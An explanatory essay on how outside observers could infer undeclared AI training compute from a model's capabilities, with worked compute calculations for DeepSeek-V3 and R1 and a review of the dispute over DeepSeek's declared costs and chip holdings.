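# Inferring undeclared AI training from observed model capabilities

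## What does it mean to infer undeclared training from a model's capabilities?

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, and that amount is one of the few things about AI development that states could plausibly agree to declare or limit. To infer undeclared training, an outside observer estimates from what a finished model can do how much computation its developer must have used, then compares the estimate with what the developer or its government reported.

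Suppose two rival states have agreed to report every large training run, and one of them reports a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, where a FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single calculation on decimal numbers. A few months later, a company in that state releases a model that does about as well on standard tests as models that other developers trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The new model appears to have needed five times the declared compute. The compute discrepancy is the compute inferred from a model divided by the compute declared for it, which here is 5. A value near 1 is consistent with the declaration. A value of 5 might mean that the state lied, but the company may also have found a better way to train or copied abilities from somebody else's model, or the estimate may be wrong.

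### What goes into a model

A language model uses its parameters (or weights), usually billions of adjustable numbers, to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, fragments about as long as a short word. During pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts the parameters after every batch to improve the predictions. This gives the model most of its general knowledge. Post-training then uses narrower material, such as examples of good answers or problems whose solutions a computer can check, to make the model follow instructions and reason through problems.

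Training requires some arithmetic for every parameter that each token passes through, so the total amount of arithmetic grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. This total is the training compute. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 10²⁵ FLOP for the most powerful systems of 2024.

A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a rule starts to apply. Regulators like to use training compute because it tracks ability reasonably well and requires physical chips, which a government can count. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to pick out models that may pose systemic risks, and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid new training runs above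 10²⁴ FLOP. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) argues that rule-makers should ultimately choose thresholds by the capabilities that would result. That requires reasoning from compute to capabilities, whereas an observer trying to detect undeclared training has to reason from capabilities back to compute. The two are only loosely linked. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence and has built its proposals on compute limits, describes training compute in the *Summary* of its verification research as only "a useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capabilities.

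How much an outsider can see depends on how the developer releases the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download (open weights), which lets an observer count the parameters and run any test. Others keep the model closed and sell access to it, so the observer sees little beyond its answers. A developer can also withhold a model entirely, which leaves outsiders nothing to test.

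Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student picks up much of the teacher's ability for far less compute than the teacher took, so its ability is a poor guide to the compute used in its own training run. If the teacher belongs to a foreign company, the student's developer may have declared everything truthfully. But there is a violation if the teacher is the developer's own secret model, even though the declaration for the student could be accurate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an argument by Pistillo and Villalobos that a developer could train a teacher above a threshold, never deploy it, and distil it into a marketable model below the threshold.

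### From the model back to the compute

The chain of inference has four steps:

1. Observe the model. The observer runs it on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and, if the weights are public, reads off its size.
2. Estimate its compute, either from its design and the amount of text it trained on, or from its scores, by comparison with models of known compute.
3. Allow for other causes: better methods, better data, distillation, errors in the estimate.
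4. Compare whatever remains with the declaration.

Most of the difficulty sits in the third step. An estimate from test scores gives the compute that *other* developers would have needed for the same ability, and the developer in question may have needed more or less. A little arithmetic makes the problem plain:

inferred ÷ declared = (inferred ÷ actual) × (actual ÷ declared)

The last factor is the concealment, which the observer wants to know. The factor before it covers everything else, from clever engineering to a bad estimate. The observer can measure only the product, which is 5 in the example. A state that used five times what it declared would produce a 5, but so would an honest state whose company trained five times more efficiently than its rivals, or a state that declared half of what it used and whose company was 2.5 times more efficient.

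The observer needs an upper limit on how much of the discrepancy could have an innocent explanation. Suppose there were good reason to think that no developer could beat its rivals' efficiency by more than a factor of three. A discrepancy of 30 would then leave at least a factor of 10 unexplained, while efficiency alone could account for a discrepancy of 3. If measurement error could also put the estimate off by a factor of three in either direction, the true discrepancy behind a measured 5 could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 15.

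The compute needed to reach a given level of ability also falls over time. Scher and colleagues point out that improvements in algorithms and data rapidly raise what a model of a given training scale can do. A new model that only matches one from two years ago therefore probably needed less compute. The observer has to compare models of about the same date, and even then one laboratory may be ahead of the others in ways that it has not published.

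False alarms can also come from how the declared quantity is defined. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on pre-training but notes that future agreements may have to cover post-training or the running of finished models. If a state declares only its pre-training and the observer's estimate covers the whole training process, there will be a gap between the two even if the declaration is honest.

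The inference also works in only one direction. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is hard, as *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) explains in its discussion of the burden of proof. A surprisingly strong model is therefore some evidence of undeclared compute, but a series of unremarkable models is very weak evidence of honesty, since the state may be withholding its best one.

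### What a real discrepancy could mean

If the innocent causes do not explain the gap and the state did use more compute than it declared, it may have done any of three different things, which call for different checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into subgoals that happen to match these three possibilities.

The state may have understated a declared run, so that the training took place where and when the state said but lasted longer or used more chips. The matching subgoal is to confirm that declared models were trained as their developers claim, for example by re-running part of the recorded work on machines that both sides trust.

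Or the state may have carried out a secret run in data centres that inspectors know about, disguised as another job. Inspectors can check for this by accounting for chip-hours. Each data centre has a limited number, so the more that inspectors can verify were used for declared work, the fewer could have gone to a hidden run.

The remaining possibility is a training run on unknown machines, either in a hidden data centre or across a large scattered collection of chips. Logs from known sites can't help find such a run, so investigators have to search through the chip supply chain, intelligence services and insiders.

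If a model is more capable than its declared training would explain, the developer may have understated a declared run or carried out a secret one. Either could produce the same model, so the discrepancy alone cannot establish which happened or where the training took place. At most, it gives a reason to investigate by other methods, perhaps by requesting an inspection at short notice.

The ratio exists only if the state attributes the model to a declared run. If a strong model appears without a declaration, the observer instead compares the estimate with the reporting threshold. This is easier because the observer needs to show only that the run was above the threshold, and a run far above it leaves a lot of room for error in the estimate.

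### Where verification proposals put capability evidence

Researchers have written a lot about how states could check agreements on AI, but little of it concerns observed capabilities. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres. Five are "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods a state can use without the other side's permission.

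| Method | What it could reveal | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Data centres, from satellite images and heat | Build underground; pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites or projects | Keep the organisation small and secretive |
| Energy monitoring | Power use typical of large chip clusters | Mask the consumption; build inside a power plant |
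| Customs data | Unusual imports of chips and parts | Make chips at home; use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |

Observed capability is not on this list or among the other five methods, which are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, location tracking, and automatic reporting by the chips themselves. It may be missing because they count only methods that could directly detect a breach, and they offer the ten as a starting point, not a full survey. They do cite a precedent with the same logic, in which economists compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and used the mismatch to suggest that the growth figures were too high.

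There is a case for adding capability to the five national technical means. Those five all cover inputs or the people who handle them, and none of the evasions in the table would make the resulting model weaker. A state that trains underground on chips bought through shell companies still ends up with a capable model. To defeat the capability check, it has to hide the model, which means giving up some of its benefits, or make it underperform on purpose.

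Scher and Thiergart discuss the use of capability evidence under the name "external deployment monitoring". They think it may be relatively easy to infer the rough capability of systems in use from their economic impact and the state of automation, or simply by interacting with them. They rate the feasibility as medium, with one to three years of development, and see room for new research on inferring general capabilities from scraps of information about deployment. They place the method under model evaluations, because a state might submit a weak model for testing and use a stronger one in practice, and they say intelligence services should watch for signs of far more capable models in use. The method therefore compares the capabilities of deployed models with those of the tested model, not with declared compute. They also warn that two of the most important uses of advanced AI, cyber operations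 and AI development itself, may be hard to detect.

Baker and colleagues' scheme relies mainly on six layers of verification: security features in chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Open-source information, such as news reports and social media posts, is one of fifteen supplements, which they consider either too narrow to complete any verification task or clearly possible to circumvent. They accept that it could expose forbidden deployment through the deployment's economic, scientific or military effects. But they caution that these effects may show only after the harm is done, that a violator can delay them by using the model inside one organisation, and that it may be hard to tell quickly whether an advance came from forbidden AI, permitted AI or ordinary work. This last difficulty is the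 third step of the chain again, on the scale of a whole economy.

Harack and colleagues consider unilateral methods more generally, including satellites and espionage. They conclude that these methods limit how far a state can get away with false or incomplete declarations, but cannot reliably verify compliance with AI regulation on their own. To make the problem harder, they assume, among other things, that algorithmic progress may drastically increase what a given amount of compute can do. If it does, a model's capabilities will be a poor guide to the compute used to train it, just when states would most want such a guide.

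*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues more strongly for capability tests, saying that controls tied only to training compute must eventually be supplemented with capability-based or output-based evaluation. Its reasons are distillation and efficiency gains, which are also the two main innocent explanations for a compute discrepancy. If dangerous models come to need little compute to train, capability tests will be useful because they measure the danger directly, but they will reveal less and less about how many chips someone used.

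If nuclear safeguards are a guide, evidence from a model's capabilities would be one source among several. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency compares what states report with what its inspectors collect and with other material, including open sources. For AI, Krawec proposes a public database of model releases, research papers, patent filings and hardware shipping data, which she rates highly feasible because it needs no one's consent. She also suggests that developers could voluntarily publish summaries of their compute use, which she considers less feasible because it depends on their goodwill. Together, the database and the summaries would let an analyst compare an observed model with the compute its developer declared.

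No treaty currently requires states to declare training compute. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and Krawec notes that AI has no international regulatory body. The United Nations has so far offered only expert advice, in its Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on highly capable general-purpose models. The test cases are therefore companies, above all the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose account of its own compute became disputed under American controls on chip exports. A company's claim is an awkward substitute for a treaty declaration because the company chooses what to count, and no inspector has the right to visit if the numbers look wrong.

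## How is the compute behind a training run calculated?

There are two standard ways to calculate a model's training compute. One counts the arithmetic required to train the model, and the other estimates how much arithmetic the chips carried out. Both measure the same quantity, so the results should roughly agree if the developer's figures are right.

### Counting from the model

Each training token involves two rounds of arithmetic. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training software works out from the error in the prediction how to adjust the parameters. For each layer of the model it needs to know how far the layer's own parameters contributed to the error, and how much of the error to pass back to the layer before. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of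 deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, explains that each of these two calculations costs about as much as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds 4 FLOP per parameter, which brings the total to 6:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

In a dense model, every parameter is active for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so their parameters don't count toward the compute used to process it.

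The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. The compute this step requires grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the formula with a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the detailed count gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%.

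### Counting from the chips

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how many FLOP per second a chip can do. No training run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind Epoch's database, gives 30% to 50% as the typical utilisation for large runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60%.

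Developers often don't disclose their utilisation, so Epoch prefers the first formula when it has the inputs. Erben and colleagues recommend the second for regulators, because it covers any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. They report that the two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two, even when the estimator has to guess some inputs.

Engineers usually measure utilisation by dividing the arithmetic the model needed, which is what the first formula calculates, by the arithmetic the chips could have done in the same time. If an observer uses the developer's own utilisation figure, the two calculations therefore agree by construction. The calculations are independent checks on each other only if the utilisation figure comes from somewhere else, such as other developers' runs on similar chips.

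### DeepSeek-V3 worked both ways

DeepSeek-V3 makes a good worked example because its developer published the inputs to both formulas. The technical report from DeepSeek (2024) gives the model 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. It puts the whole of training at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, including 2.664 million for pre-training, on a cluster of 2,048. The first formula gives:

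6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using total parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, about 18 times too much, and would put the model well above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ when it is actually below.

The peak speed in the second formula depends on the number format. Chips can store each number in 16 binary digits (bits) or, less precisely, in 8, and they run about twice as fast in 8-bit. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper by DeepSeek engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), implies a 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second for each H800. At that peak and Epoch's typical utilisation, the pre-training hours come to between 2.8 × 10²⁴ and 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that contains the first formula's answer.

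It is more informative to run the calculation backwards. Spreading 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 2.664 million chip-hours means that each chip averaged about 343 trillion FLOP per second. The utilisation follows from whichever peak one compares that with:

| Peak speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|
| 989 (16-bit) | 35% |
| 1,500 (8-bit, Epoch's assumption) | 23% |
| about 1,980 (8-bit, twice the 16-bit figure) | 17% |

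Dividing by all 2.788 million hours would lower these percentages by less than a twentieth. According to *How DeepSeek Did It*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the run used 8-bit numbers for operations such as linear transformations and 16- or 32-bit numbers for others. Since linear transformations make up most of the arithmetic, the lower rows are probably the fairer comparison.

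Epoch AI made this check in its newsletter soon after DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model built on V3, when many people suspected the company of hiding compute. If DeepSeek had left out chip-hours, the implied utilisation should look too high, but it looks ordinary or low. Epoch called it "unspectacular" and found no evidence of under-reporting. It was more puzzled by why the run had needed so many chip-hours. Its explanation was that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model sit on different chips, so data has to keep moving between them. It roughly estimated that sending tokens to their experts in the forward pass alone could have taken more than 11 days over the slower network links, and the return trips and the backward pass would have multiplied that. DeepSeek had to overlap this traffic with computation to finish in about 55 days.

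The check also gives a minimum for the GPU hours. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so even entirely in 8-bit, a run of this size would have needed at least about 460,000 H800 hours, and a lower declared figure can't be correct.

DeepSeek's other published figures are also consistent. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token with attention included, compared with 222 billion from the simple formula. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 386 trillion per second for each chip. They report a measured speed of 385 trillion or 432 trillion, depending on how attention is counted. This agreement is reassuring about the company's bookkeeping, although both sets of figures come from the company itself. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), an outside source, used general scaling formulas to calculate 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about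 2.5 million chip-hours, also close to the reported total.

### What an outsider can check

DeepSeek published V3's weights, so anyone can confirm its size. Epoch did this from the model's configuration file, which lists 58 mixture-of-experts layers with 256 selectable experts in each. Every expert has three tables of 2,048 × 7,168 parameters, so the selectable experts total 653 billion parameters, nearly all of the declared 671 billion. In each of these layers, a token uses eight of the selectable experts plus one that every token shares, so anyone can also check how many parameters are active per token.

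The number of training tokens can't be inferred from a model's size. Training changes the values of the parameters but not how many there are, so a model trained on 30 trillion tokens takes up the same space as one trained on 15 trillion. Epoch judged DeepSeek's figure of 14.8 trillion reasonable because other models of this scale used similar amounts. But DeepSeek is the only source for the figure, and the compute estimate is directly proportional to it.

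Figures for the compute used in failed and repeated runs also depend on the developer's word. DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model and repeat part of the training, and that its cost figures exclude earlier research and small-scale experiments. An agreement would have to specify whether such work counts, because the final weights would not show how much of it there was.

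Synthetic data raises a similar problem, because a model needs compute to write training material for another. DeepSeek, for example, used a model from its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning during post-training. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, generating synthetic data counts towards training compute, according to a trade-press report, PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Erben and colleagues point out that it is hard to audit a dataset for synthetic text or to tell which model wrote it.

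The compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training reinforces its better answers, is even harder to estimate from outside. Epoch's estimate for the main reinforcement-learning phase of R1 relied on several guesses. From figures in DeepSeek's paper, Epoch inferred about 8,000 training steps and an average answer of 4,000 tokens. The paper did not give the number of questions per step or attempts per question, so Epoch used 1,024 and 64, from DeepSeek's earlier work. It also assumed 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token instead of 6, because V3's attention takes a lot of compute when the model writes long answers. The result was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a bit under a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. If DeepSeek used 512 questions per step, which Epoch considered quite plausible, the true figure would be half that.

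### Guessing the size of a closed model

When a developer keeps the weights private, an outsider also has to guess the number of parameters. The usual clues are how much the developer charges, how fast the model generates text, and how well it answers factual questions.

Larger models cost more to run, so a model's price should give some indication of its size. In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (2026), Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti fitted a curve to the prices of models whose size is public. Within any one year, price accounted for only about half of the variation in size (R² between 0.45 and 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The curve gave a range of 14 to 150 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 145,000 trillion for GPT-5.2 Pro, an unusually expensive OpenAI model. The researchers present the GPT-5.2 Pro figure as a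 sign that the method fails outside the range of its data. Price also depends on the seller's markup. Epoch noted that OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for its o1 model when DeepSeek charged $2.20 for R1, which performed about as well, and attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's markup.

Speed is a better clue because a chip has to read the active parameters from memory to produce each token, so a smaller model can write faster on the same hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* applied this reasoning to GPT-4o, which OpenAI served at 100 to 150 tokens per second. But an outsider doesn't know what hardware is used or how many users' requests each chip handles at once. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more.

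Li instead proposes measuring the model's factual knowledge. A model can work out many answers by reasoning, but it can't deduce the founding year of an obscure museum, so it has to store that fact in its parameters. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and Morris and colleagues later estimated about 3.6. Picking one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter the model needs four or five parameters to store the year. A model that can recall a great many obscure facts must therefore have many parameters.

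Bojie Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models of known size on them, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). When a new model's size is estimated from its score, the 90% range extends about a factor of three in either direction.

The uncertainty is larger for closed models. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* reran the first version of the study and found that 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The scoring code also raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often, and so inflated the size estimates for large ones. Fixing both problems lowered the estimates for the leading closed models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied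 with estimates under a dozen combinations of scoring rule and reference models, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Li also conceded that the method could not yet estimate the size of closed models reliably. The revised paper reports ranges instead of single numbers.

A model's factual recall also depends on its training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that model size and the frequency of a topic in the training data together explained about 60% of the variation in factual recall across 16 dense models. If a developer's data happened to cover the test topics well, its model would seem larger than it is.

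Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tries to avoid this problem by testing models on texts that almost every developer's data contains, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible. The model is given a few words and has to predict the next one, and larger models remember more. Across 19 dense models, every estimate fell within a factor of two of the true size. For mixture-of-experts models the method gives only a minimum, which ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size across 16 open models. The minimum for Claude Opus 4.6 is 433 billion parameters, which is consistent with almost any serious guess. Nikolić also assumes that the developer isn't trying to hide the model's size. A developer under a treaty might try to hide it, and could make the model look smaller by training it to forget famous books.

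Even a good estimate of a model's total size is not enough to calculate its training compute. The formula uses active parameters, but Li found that recall in mixture-of-experts models follows total parameters more closely. Two of the open models that Nikolić tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, are close in total size, at 397 and 424 billion parameters. But Qwen3.5 has 17 billion active parameters and ERNIE 4.5 has 47 billion, so their compute per token differs almost threefold. The formula also uses the number of training tokens, which is unknown too. Epoch's database grades its compute estimate for GPT-4 as "speculative", which means that the estimate is based mostly on guessed inputs and that its 90% range runs from 31 times lower to 31 times higher.

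### Consistency and completeness

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator ask for both calculations and treat a more than tenfold difference between the results as evidence of a breach. They admit that this would not catch fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both.

A developer could pass this check by understating its training tokens and chip-hours by the same factor. Suppose DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens over 5.3 million chip-hours, and had reported half of each. The implied utilisation would still be 35%, and the weights would still match the declared size. To catch this, an inspector would need data that the developer doesn't control. Erben and colleagues suggest electricity use, if someone else measures it, and the records of the cloud company that rented out the chips.

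Runs that the developer doesn't report at all are even harder to detect, because both formulas apply to one run at a time. DeepSeek could have reported V3's chip-hours accurately while training a larger model on other machines, and every figure in this check would be the same. Detecting the other run would require evidence about the company's whole chip fleet and its total spending.

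## Did DeepSeek use more compute than it declared?

The most quoted number from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 is the $5.576 million cost of training the model. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours it reported by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounted for $5.328 million, extending the length of text the model could handle for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000. The company warned in the same passage that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove one part of a design to see how much difference it makes.

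The number attracted little public attention until DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and investors began to doubt that AI developers would need so many expensive chips. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported that DeepSeek said it had made R1 for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost. But the $6 million was the cost of V3, the model that R1 was built on. DeepSeek had not published a figure for R1.

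McKenna also reported several doubts. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, had told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, until recently Nvidia's flagship chip. He said the company couldn't talk about them because of American export controls. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, replied "Obviously" on X. Ted Mortonson, a strategist at the investment bank Baird, doubted that DeepSeek could have built its model with H800s, a restricted version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China. The investor Gavin Baker accepted that a $6 million run was possible, but only for a laboratory that had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and had much larger clusters available.

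Two longer analyses soon followed. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 but also the H800 and the much weaker H20. It put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 had cost about what one should have expected from the trend.

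### Four quantities behind one number

These people were often arguing about different things. Some were talking about the final training run, some about all the research behind it, and others about the chips DeepSeek owned or the money it had spent.

| Quantity | What DeepSeek declared | What others alleged or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 2.788 million H800 hours for V3; later, 147,000 for R1 | H800s could not have been enough (Mortonson) |
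| All research runs | Excluded from the V3 figure, with no amount given | Hundreds of millions of dollars (Baker) |
| Chips owned | A cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 | 50,000 H100s (Wang); about 50,000 Hopper chips of mixed types (Patel and colleagues) |
| Money spent | $5.576 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1, at rental prices | About $1.6 billion on servers and $944 million to operate them (Patel and colleagues) |

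Only the first row is a declaration of training compute. DeepSeek could own 50,000 chips and have spent well over a billion dollars on them without misstating the size of any training run.

### The declared runs

The arithmetic check of V3's chip-hours showed no sign of under-reporting, and none of these critics proposed a different figure for the run. Patel and colleagues call the $6 million headline figure "wrong" because people took it for the whole cost of the model, but they too describe it as the GPU cost of the pre-training run. Amodei took the figure at face value, though he noted that outsiders could not check the number of training tokens.

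Mortonson's doubt about the H800 has a fairly good answer. According to Patel and colleagues, the H800 has the same computing power as the H100, and the restriction applies to how fast the chips exchange data. That makes a large run harder to organise. So if DeepSeek had secretly trained V3 on smuggled H100s, it would have lied about the chips, but its figure for training compute could still have been correct.

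DeepSeek did not disclose R1's training compute in its first paper on the model. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek left the figure out because it would have shown that the company had more GPUs than it had implied. Epoch AI estimated from the details in the paper that training R1 cost about $1 million on top of the cost of V3. The main phase of reinforcement learning alone accounted for that much, and a second phase might have doubled it. But Epoch's guess at the number of questions per training step could also have been double the true number, so it kept $1 million as a rough total and thought the estimate was about equally likely to be too high or too low.

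In September 2025 DeepSeek published its own figure in *Nature*. The revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. Of these hours, 101,000 went to R1-Zero, a preliminary model trained to reason through reinforcement learning alone; 5,000 to creating fine-tuning examples; and 41,000 to R1 itself. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the base model cost roughly $6 million more, and that the total is still far below the tens of millions that rival models are thought to have cost.

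If DeepSeek's figure is right, Epoch's cost estimate was 3.4 times too high. Its compute estimate was much further off. The revised paper gives 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each, whereas Epoch had assumed 1,024 questions and 64 attempts. Over R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, that makes about 5.3 million answers, compared with the more than 500 million implied by Epoch's assumptions. With the rest of Epoch's method unchanged, the main phase comes to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of Epoch's 6.1 × 10²³.

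If a treaty inspector had compared Epoch's estimate with an honest declaration, the two compute figures would have differed by a factor of about 100, almost entirely because Epoch guessed two settings wrong. Epoch had flagged these settings as its biggest source of uncertainty, but the largest error it mentioned was a factor of two.

The dollar estimate was closer because a second error offset the first. Epoch had assumed that the chips would be as productive in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. If answers averaged the 4,000 tokens that Epoch assumed, the published figures imply that each chip averaged only about 17 trillion FLOP per second, under 2% of its 16-bit peak. Longer answers would raise this somewhat. Low utilisation is not surprising when chips spend much of their time generating answers one token at a time, although Epoch had considered even 5% unrealistically low. As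 with V3, such a low figure does not support the suspicion that DeepSeek hid chip-hours, though the company supplied both the settings and the hours.

### Research, chips and money

DeepSeek has said that it used compute beyond its final runs, but the amount is unknown. Patel and colleagues say a team spent several months and many GPU hours developing multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory a model needs while it generates text. The revised R1 paper mentions preparatory experiments on A100s with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, but doesn't give the hours they took. Baker's figure of "hundreds of millions" is an investor's guess at the scale of the whole effort, not an estimate based on known experiments.

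The $5.576 million probably also excludes the training of the R1-series model that produced material for V3's post-training. DeepSeek's table allows only 5,000 chip-hours for all of V3's post-training, while R1-Zero later took 101,000. DeepSeek did not hide this, since it described the procedure in the same report. But a state that signed an agreement with vague accounting rules could leave out the same kind of work and still say that its declaration was accurate.

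A larger concern for verification is that a developer could train a whole model and never release it. Amodei says developers use their extra chips partly for research and sometimes to train larger models that are not ready yet or that needed more than one attempt. He was describing the industry as a whole and offered no evidence that DeepSeek had such a model.

The allegations about the number of chips were the most specific, and they also changed the most. heise's *DeepSeek* suggests that Wang may have mistaken 50,000 Hopper chips for 50,000 H100s. Amodei had made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in his essay. The difference is large, because SemiAnalysis's breakdown, as heise reports it, has only 10,000 H100s, along with 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. Nvidia greatly reduced the H20's computing power to comply with later export rules. The 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek's parent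 company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought in 2021 bring the total to 60,000. Patel and colleagues say that High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the chips and use them for trading and for running finished models as well as for training.

SemiAnalysis's article presents the count as a belief and leaves the detailed analysis to a separate product, though the count may well be right. NSDPI (2025), a policy institute at the University of Virginia, called the reports of 50,000 Hopper chips unsubstantiated. It found that DeepSeek's publications described only the A100 cluster in detail.

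American officials later made a similar accusation. According to a Reuters report that CTV News carried in September 2025, they said in June that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the export controls took effect. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Amodei points out that the controls had covered the H100 since its release, so any that DeepSeek owned must have been smuggled. H800s were legal to sell to China until October 2023. The dispute therefore matters a great deal for export enforcement, but it remained unresolved, with only each side's word to go on.

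If SemiAnalysis's numbers are correct, the H100s and H800s together could have supplied about 26 million chip-hours during the roughly 55 days of V3's pre-training, ten times what DeepSeek declared for it. That would have been enough to train a much larger model at the same time. But owning the chips does not show that DeepSeek did so, because it is equally consistent with ordinary research, trading and serving users.

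A $1.6 billion server bill is consistent with the $5.6 million declared for training V3, even though it is almost 300 times as large, because servers last for years and do many jobs. At $2 an hour, renting 60,000 chips for a year would cost about $1.05 billion, and V3's declared hours would take up about 0.5% of that year's capacity. Amodei makes the related point that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories, even though the cost of this one run was low. However, he relied on the same reported chip count, so his billion-dollar estimate does not independently confirm SemiAnalysis's.

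### The cost of distilled data

The dispute over the $5.6 million resumed in September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls DeepSeek's cost figure misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of data the company obtained through distillation.

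The agencies do not say what that cost was. They cite only DeepSeek's own report on V3 for the passage, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no independent accounting. They could mean what DeepSeek paid for the data, or what the American companies spent to develop the models that produced it.

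If they mean the purchase price, the omission is probably small. The advisory puts the total for all six companies at "billions of tokens". If DeepSeek alone had bought 10 billion at the $60 per million that OpenAI charged for o1's output, it would have paid $600,000, or about 11% of the V3 figure. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies saved money by sharing bulk subscriptions. The missing compute would be an even smaller share. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so even a teacher model with a trillion active parameters would need only 2 × 10²² FLOP to write 10 billion tokens. V3's pre-training took more than 150 times as much.

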